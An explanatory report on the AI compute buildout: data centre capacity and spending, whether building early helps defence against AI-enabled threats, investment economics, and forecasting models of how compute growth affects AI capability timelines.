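# Does building AI compute early speed up defence enough to justify a shorter timeline?

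## The compute buildout and the argument that it makes the world safer

The compute buildout is the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers use compute, short for computing power, to train AI models, run research experiments on them and operate the finished product. Models have generally become more capable as developers have used more compute, so a faster buildout tends to shorten the timeline, the expected time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Companies build mostly for profit, but there is also a safety argument for building early. The argument is that the same compute speeds up protection against AI-enabled attack, pandemics and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. If it speeds up protection enough, a shorter timeline could leave the world safer than a longer one.

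"Defence" in this argument means the protection of society and excludes military spending. Examples include a repaired flaw in a power company's software, a vaccine, and a reliable way to catch a misbehaving AI system.

### Sites, chips and money

The largest AI data centre in operation at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that measures data centres from satellite images and permits, estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

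Such a site holds AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's chips supply about two thirds of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design their own, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all AI chips. One chip uses around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025. Because the designs differ so much in computing power, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 model) that would do the same work.

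| Site | Owner | Main users | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

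These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI reckons that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking of the largest sites also changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should pass them all in 2028, at 2,263 MW.

In August 2024 the largest AI computing site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has about eighteen times that. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest site had been doubling every seven months. The electrical power of the largest site doubles more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is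 11 GW.

Computing capacity is growing more slowly across the whole industry than at the record sites. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that this is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, is growing faster than raw computing capacity. It grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This matters because agents can do much of the work of both attack and defence.

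Most of the money for the compute buildout comes from four American companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, compared with about $640 billion when the year began, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon, for instance, says only that most of its $220 billion is for its cloud business. According to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centres this year.

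Investors have begun to doubt the returns, but so far supply seems to be limiting the buildout more than their doubts are. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded what the company could provide (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

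Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from approving a data centre project to running chips at about 24 months in the United States, though OpenAI powered up the first phase of Abilene in 13. Epoch AI found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. It also estimates, roughly, that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year between decision and result, because the bottleneck moves from buying chips to constructing buildings and power plants, and eventually to constructing chip factories. So computing capacity in 2028 depends largely on what companies and governments decide now, before anyone knows exactly which dangers or defences it will produce.

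Companies have a commercial incentive to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data centre in the United States and found that each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. Doubling the electricity price would cost less. A company therefore doesn't need a safety argument to build early. The argument matters more to a government deciding whether to speed up permits, or to a developer deciding whether to slow down.

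Such decisions fall mostly to the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China.

### What the compute is for

AI developers use their chips for training, experiments and inference. Training uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Researchers run experiments, usually on a smaller scale, to find out which methods to use in the next big training run. Inference is running a trained model to do work, such as answering a question or spending two days on a programming task.

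Training takes a smaller share of AI developers' compute than many people assume. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The training runs that produce released models are a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

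If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, its final training runs would have used only about a twentieth of its compute. This figure is rough because Denain and Wu had data from three companies, with wide error bars. They also measured spending, which overstates how much computation goes into experiments, since experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, it seems safe to assume that a frontier developer's new data centre will be used mainly for experiments and inference.

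A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a handful of companies make them, and their compute has grown very fast. OpenAI went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic added compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, but a good deal of the world's AI compute still goes to users other than the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. Much of the buildout therefore does not directly advance frontier models, but it adds to the pool of chips that other people can rent, some of whom will be defenders and some attackers.

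Each of the three uses can help either side. Training a model to find security flaws in software, for example, teaches it to read code and notice where a program will accept input it should refuse. The skill is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or break in through it. Experiments lead to methods that make the next model better at finding flaws, though researchers can also use the same chips to look for ways to stop the model from helping an intruder. Inference determines how much searching gets done, so with twice the capacity a software company can check twice as much of its own code and a criminal group can probe twice as many targets.

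AI could help both attack and defence in biology too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that AI able to help design a deadly virus could also improve the systems that watch for new pathogens.

An intruder who finds a usable flaw can exploit it the same afternoon, but a defender who finds it still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Extra chips do little to speed up installation.

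### The argument in five premises

To get from "compute helps defenders" to "build early", someone has to establish five things.

1. *More compute now brings dangerous capabilities forward by some amount.* This is the cost, and supporters of the argument have to grant it. If the buildout did not speed up AI, it would not speed up defences made with AI either. What remains open is whether the amount is weeks or years.

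2. *It brings defensive tools forward too.* A tool in this sense is something that exists and works, such as a program that repairs flaws or the design for a vaccine. Nobody need have installed or manufactured it yet.

3. *Protection is in place before the threat spreads.* Protection is in place once people have the tool working where they need it. The threat spreads once ordinary attackers, and not just a few leading developers, have the dangerous capability. For cyberattacks that interval may be short: models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, as Epoch AI found in October 2026.

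4. *The gain outweighs the preparation time lost.* Legislators need time to write rules, hospitals to stock equipment, and researchers to learn how to control AI systems. Much of that work runs at the speed of people and institutions. A shorter timeline takes months away from it.

5. *Nobody can get the same defence without the earlier date.* Perhaps a government could reserve existing chips for defenders, or pay for the installation of tools that already exist. If that bought the same protection, the protection would be no reason to hurry.

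Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while the world becomes less safe. If a larger buildout makes a flaw-finding model available to everyone six months sooner, but gets the repairs onto most machines only three months sooner, defenders have lost three months overall even though AI helped them. If the numbers were reversed, they would gain three months, but that may not be enough if the repairs were otherwise going to arrive a year after the model. The many examples of AI helping defenders therefore do little by themselves to settle the dispute, because they support premise 2 and the dispute is mostly about the other premises.

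### Who accepts it and who does not

Published positions tend to accept only some of the argument's premises. In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for science and security projects, the think tank IFP, for example, accepts that AI can speed up defence and stresses the harm done by stalled progress. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines, would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. But it sees "no iron law of computer science or economics" that makes defence keep pace with attack.

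IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough for software. It is more pessimistic about parts of biology, where a bad pandemic could spread faster than the rollout of vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, so there it also wants controls on who can order synthetic DNA. IFP therefore accepts premise 2 but doubts premise 3 for some pandemics. It proposes choosing particular defensive projects and advancing them, which would make little sense if only a general acceleration of AI could deliver the defence. This proposal is in some tension with premise 5.

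IFP takes its basic logic from thinkers such as Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* called for broad research into defensive technology that avoids concentrating power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was gloomier in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he suggested that once destructive technologies are widely available, the only workable answer might be surveillance everywhere or a single world power. If he is right, premise 3 fails for the worst threats, however early the defensive tools arrive.

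Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build data centres faster, partly for safety reasons. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race led by such governments carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. Their argument is about who should be ahead, and they say explicitly that they want the democratic share of the buildout to grow without asking for the whole buildout to go faster. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still think that the world's timeline is too short.

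Others would hold back frontier AI development. Some in the AI safety community have proposed requiring developers to get a licence for any model above a certain amount of training compute, a scheme that IFP regards as brittle. Supporters of such limits can accept that AI helps defenders but reject premise 4, because they value the extra time more than the defensive tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also called for a slower pace at the frontier, while the company runs its models at two of the five sites in the table above.

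## What makes a buildout premature

People who say that companies are building data centres too early can mean different things. An investor usually means that the sites will open before enough customers are willing to pay for them (the demand standard). An engineer may mean that chips are improving so fast that the same money would buy much more computing in a year or two (the cost standard). Someone worried about safety means that the sites will bring dangerous capabilities before society has the defences and institutions to handle them (the preparedness standard). The safety argument depends on the preparedness standard, but most of the public dispute in late 2026 has been about demand.

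A buildout can be premature by one standard and not by another. Suppose a developer fills a new data centre with paying customers from the day it opens, and uses part of the site to train a model that finds software flaws faster than hospitals can repair them. The site meets the demand standard but was built too early by the preparedness standard. Suppose instead that the customers stay away, and the lender sells the chips cheaply to universities that use them to look for vaccines. Investors built too early, but nobody else is worse off, and some people may be much better off. On the cost standard, anyone who bought Nvidia H100s in 2023 could have had more computing per dollar by waiting for newer chips, but would have had to do without the H100s in the meantime.

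### The value of waiting

A company that has built a data centre cannot get its money back if it changes its mind. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to make such an investment as an option, meaning a right to spend the money later without any obligation to do so. Economists call this a real option because it concerns a physical asset instead of shares. Investing now uses up the option, so building today is justified only if the expected profit exceeds the value of keeping the choice open.

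Suppose a company can build a site for $10 billion. In a year it will learn whether the site is worth $16 billion or $6 billion, and both are equally likely. The average is $11 billion, so building now brings an expected profit of $1 billion. If the company waits, it builds only in the good case and makes $6 billion half the time, an expected profit of $3 billion. Ignoring interest, building now makes sense only if the extra year of use is worth more than $2 billion. Waiting would have no advantage if the company learned nothing during the year, or if it could always resell the site for what it paid.

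The same reasoning applies to preparedness, where the step is even harder to undo. Even if a developer stops selling a model, nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Most of the loss in the bad case would also fall on people who never invested, so a company can judge the value of waiting correctly for itself and still build too early for everyone else. But waiting only helps if people use the time to install defences or find out how good those defences are. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance if patients die for lack of a medicine that AI would have helped to find.

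Companies already act on part of this logic. Epoch AI argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold expansion of compute all at once. It expected companies to expand about tenfold at a time, selling products and checking the returns before each new step. But those returns are financial, and the process doesn't require anyone to check how many power companies have repaired their software.

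### What a year's wait buys in chips

If chips' performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, a company that waits a year to spend $10 billion gets 1.4 times the compute it would get today, but it has none during that year. A company that spends the same amount today has done a year's work by then, and the late buyer closes that gap by 0.4 of a year's work each year. The late buyer catches up in total work done two and a half years after its purchase, or three and a half years from now.

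Epoch AI's data on the largest sites allow a rough check on the 40%. Computing capacity at these sites doubles every seven months and electrical power every ten, which is 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year. Computing per watt has therefore risen by about 43% a year. Computing per dollar rises just as fast if the cost of a gigawatt of data centre stays constant. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts that cost at about $41 billion. If chip designers charge more per watt for newer chips, computing per dollar rises more slowly. At 25% a year, the late buyer would need five years from today to draw level.

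For a company that sells computing, even a 40% gain may not justify waiting a year, because the price of computing tends to fall as better chips arrive. If that price falls exactly in step with cost, the late buyer sells 1.4 times as much at 1/1.4 of the price, and so earns the same income as the early buyer, but a year later. Under the same assumption, a chip with a five-year life earns about 35% of its lifetime revenue in its first year. This helps explain why builders care more about avoiding delay than about getting the best possible chip.

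Suppose a defender has to check all the software that a country's hospitals use. The late buyer finishes about five months after the early buyer if the job takes the early buyer two years, but about five months before if it takes the early buyer five. If a threat arrives within three and a half years, the early buyer will have done more defensive computing by then, but unfortunately the same arithmetic applies to an attacker.

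### The case that builders are ahead of demand

On 14 October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects owners to get no more than $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. They might then have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of their spending.

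Part of the gap comes from when Gartner stops counting. It expects spending to approach $2 trillion a year by 2030, and a site that opens in 2030 will earn nearly all its revenue after that year. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. Its estimate is therefore consistent with a buildout that is a few years too early for investors, and doesn't show that the world will never need the sites.

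MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that a slowdown in data center construction would help AI developers. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Each company trains ever more expensive models for fear that the other will pull ahead. If construction slows, they argue, training becomes more expensive and a rival's breakthrough less likely, so both companies can spend less on training and use more of their compute for inference, which brings in the revenue. They also argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and cite as evidence that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model at the time, levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

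A shift from training models to serving customers could matter as much for preparedness as the number of sites, because a chip that answers customers' questions does less to advance the frontier than one that trains the next model. But developers may not be training for normal business uses at all. The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, made this point in a November column arguing for a pause in data centre construction, published in German in Tageblatt as *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026). He observes that AI can solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while his bank still has no reliable chatbot to sort out a money transfer. Most companies are adopting AI slowly, yet developers put huge amounts of compute into models that few customers can fully use, because they expect the first laboratory with a fully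 self-improving model to gain enormously from it.

Rajan also argues in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (Project Syndicate, May 2026) that a more limited rollout would give governments and workers more time to adjust. He was writing about jobs, however, and even if a year is enough to retrain workers, it may not be enough to secure a water system.

For a while, falling share prices seemed to support the doubters. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, and Nvidia fell 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Many investors feared that Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would slow data centre construction. MacCarthy and Klaus instead blame overinvestment, and point out that AI shares were falling before the election. They are right about the timing, as this was the index's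 fifth fall of more than 500 points since mid-October, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

The later movements fit neither explanation well. The market recovered most of that loss within a week (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). It fell again around the time Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The fall was so steep that President Trump intervened to reinstate him (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). On 1 December Nvidia's shares were still about 34% below their October record, while the broader S&P 500 index was 5.3% below its own (The Korea Times, 2026, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*). Share prices reflect guesses about elections, interest rates and one company's management as well as about demand, so they are weak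 evidence that the buildout is too early by the demand standard, and no evidence about preparedness.

Builders reply that they cannot keep up with the customers they already have. Microsoft was still short of capacity in October. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025, according to figures Dario Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

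Both sides could be right, because customers may want more computing than exists in 2026 and still be too few to fill the sites that open in 2030. Some of today's demand comes from AI developers who pay for training with investors' money. Amodei explained that a model can earn more than it cost while its developer loses money, because the developer is already spending far more on the next model. If investors stopped paying for the next model, that part of the demand would shrink quickly.

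### Deciding years ahead

Nobody will settle these questions before companies have to commit to the next sites. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer must wait for compute at each scale:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
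| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Elon Musk's company xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, which is unusually fast. But Amodei told Patel that Anthropic has to decide how much compute to buy a year or two before it knows what customers will want. He said that if it bought $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Being wrong about growth by one year would be enough to bankrupt the company.

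Developers can extrapolate from revenue figures, but nobody publishes comparable data on how fast hospitals repair their software or how well researchers can control an AI system, so forecasting preparedness two years ahead is mostly guesswork. Downloadable models are only six to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. In the two years between approving a site and opening it, three successive hacking abilities could each appear at a leading developer and then become available to everyone.

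A developer can put off deciding on part of an AI campus. About two thirds of the cost is computing equipment and one third is buildings and power, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The buildings and power take longest to complete. For a one-gigawatt site, a developer could commit roughly $14 billion to them at the start and decide whether to spend the other $27 billion on equipment a year or more later, when it knows more about customers, chips and defences.

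This works less well for the industry as a whole, because chip factories also have long lead times. A company that has borrowed against a finished site cannot easily leave it empty. And if many powered buildings stood empty, capability could jump once someone filled them with chips.

### After a bust

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American buildout will take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. He projects that the capital spending of the five largest builders will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. More of the money therefore has to come from outside investors, including lenders, who must be repaid even if demand falls short.

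Earlier busts ruined investors but left useful infrastructure behind. British shareholders lost heavily on railways in the late 1840s, but trains ran on many of the lines for generations. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone then needed. Several went bankrupt, and the cheap capacity they left helped carry internet traffic over the following decade.

Chips lose their value much faster than railway track or optical fibre. If the computing a dollar buys grows 40% a year, a five-year-old chip does about a fifth of the computing that the same money buys new. *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences* (DeLong, 2025) quotes a data centre executive who worried that a site used only for training might in ten years be "a shed with obsolete GPUs" (AI chips). The buildings and power connections should keep their value for longer.

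In the first years after a bust, though, most of the chips would probably keep running. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $27,000 of equipment for every kilowatt of power. Running that equipment for a year takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $900 at an assumed ten cents each. Cooling and staff cost extra, but someone who bought the equipment from a bankrupt owner at a tenth of its original price could rent it out very cheaply and still make money. A bust would slow new construction much more than it reduced the computing already in use.

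The cheap computing might go to companies that repair hospital software or to criminals, or it might stay with the surviving AI developers. Amodei said that when demand falls short, a developer has more compute left over for research, so it trains stronger models at a loss. A developer that built too early from its investors' point of view could therefore bring dangerous capabilities forward faster than one that judged demand correctly, for as long as its money lasted.

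## How much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive with more compute

A data centre that brings a dangerous hacking model forward by ten days has to do much less for defenders to justify the shorter timeline than one that brings it forward by two years, so Premise 1 needs a figure for how much sooner the model arrives. The published forecasting models mostly estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly than expected, or stopped growing, because money ran short or governments stepped in. Using them to estimate the effect of building more compute is an inference that their builders didn't test.

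### From compute growth to longer tasks

Most of the models measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a task's length by how long human experts need to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any AI doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially.

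Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two trends with two equations. The first turns compute into capability:

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, *A* doubles. The product of *A* and *C* is the effective compute, and *F* is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon.

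The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is experiment compute, the compute used to try out new methods. A higher λ means that extra experiments speed up discovery more. A higher β means that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as the easy ones run out. The form comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

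To forecast the horizon, we can take logarithms of the first equation and differentiate. This gives the horizon's growth rate as γ times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E* to the power λ, divided by *A* to the power β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this ratio stays constant only when algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If algorithms grow faster than that, their growth slows because improvements become too hard to find, and if they grow more slowly, the extra experiments speed it up again.

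Finally, suppose that developers keep splitting their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, *R*:

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times \text{growth rate of } R$$

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. That is only possible if *F* is a power law. If *F* remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

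Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89, so 10% more R&D compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 9%. Roughly half of that gain comes from bigger training runs and half from better algorithms.

Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 2.5 hours. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 64 times as long, or six doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI reaches a one-month horizon in three and a half years. Now suppose compute growth halves, so that compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling. The horizon then doubles every 14 months, and reaching one month takes seven years. If the slowdown starts only after the first three doublings, it takes five and a quarter years. The further away a milestone is when compute growth slows, the longer the delay.

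This simple version leaves out growth in the number of researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include the growth of OpenAI's staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the doubling time becomes about 13 months. They also assume that AI systems won't do research well enough to speed up progress without more hardware. The possibility that they might is more important than staff growth.

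### The check on Llama and Qwen

The theory predicts that if models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

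This gave them 30 data points. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but gave them all the same slope. This slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in the horizon (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same text, so the biggest had too little data to make full use of its compute. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that keeps flattening fitted better still, at 0.972. If that curve is right, every further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, and a slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

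The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Other theories would also predict a straight line. The same data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold, so the evidence doesn't show precisely how much of past progress came from compute.

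### The forecast and what 2026 did to it

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. On these projections, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because AI is further from that milestone when the slowdown begins.

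So far AI has advanced well ahead of even the faster line. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within months, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double twice more, to a work month, by about the middle of 2027.

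The horizon now grows about twice as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025, with no sign that compute growth has doubled. This is evidence against a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth, but it doesn't test the slowdown itself, which wasn't expected until about 2028. One reason for the faster horizon growth may be that developers now use their compute differently. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. This works only until that share stops rising. Another reason may be that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

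Measurement problems could also account for some of the acceleration. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the models' capabilities have become harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, about four months of progress at the current pace.

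A tenfold increase in the time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI systems crossed that easier range before 2026, which makes this year's progress on longer tasks more impressive.

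The time horizon is also only an indirect measure of danger. For software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon at around 20 times METR's figure. Its author had expected about four times. Breaking into a computer system is often easy to check, since an intruder usually knows whether the attempt worked. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals about 15 months of progress. Hacking ability may therefore arrive more than a year earlier than a forecast based on METR's general measure, while abilities that take a long laboratory experiment to check may arrive later.

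### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has built a similar but more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares it with earlier models that also combine training compute and better software into one measure, effective compute. The oldest of these, by Cotra, gave a median date of 2050.

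The first big milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 one of the model's developers used Kokotajlo's settings to see what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing:

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | From there to superintelligence |
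|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | About 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 costs about nine years, and stopping two years later costs only about one.

The size of the effect depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly research responds to more of each input. The developers assume, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. They assume that a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles productivity, or perhaps triples it if the extra people also do some of the research. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the developers expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. They assumed that growth in human labour would slow from about twofold a year to 1.5-fold. At these rates, experiment compute adds about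 30–55% a year to research effort and labour adds about 10–20%, so roughly 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute.

If compute stops growing, that 70% disappears, but software progress slows gradually over years because researchers keep the chips they already have. In the first year they can run almost as many experiments as they would have run anyway. By the twelfth year they have a tiny fraction of the compute they would otherwise have had. Averaged over those twelve years, software improves at about half its normal speed. The freeze also ends the growth of training compute, which had supplied about half of all progress. Overall progress therefore runs at about a quarter of its normal speed, so the three years of progress that remained in 2027 take twelve.

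A freeze in 2029 gives developers two more years to add chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, they have about six times as much compute for experiments. Only about 1.2 years of normal progress remain, so AI reaches the milestone after about 2.2 years, before most of the damage sets in.

The developers have since changed the settings several times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the assumed doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon an Automated Coder would need (at 80% reliability) from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the milestone, because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.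 The developers now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and also considered revenue.

The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

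If they are right, the nine-year figure is badly out of date. A freeze at the start of 2027 would come about a year or less before the key milestone, so the 2029 run, which suggests a delay of about a year, is probably the better guide. This is only an analogy, since developers will have fewer chips in 2027 than the model gave them for 2029, and AI already does more of the research. But it shows that a freeze can lose value quickly while people discuss it.

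### Which compute matters

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments during those six weeks, and the next model benefits from whatever they find.

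A waiting period stops a company from using a new model for AI research until some time after it has finished the model. That slows research itself, so it has a larger effect in the AI Futures Model:

| Change | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
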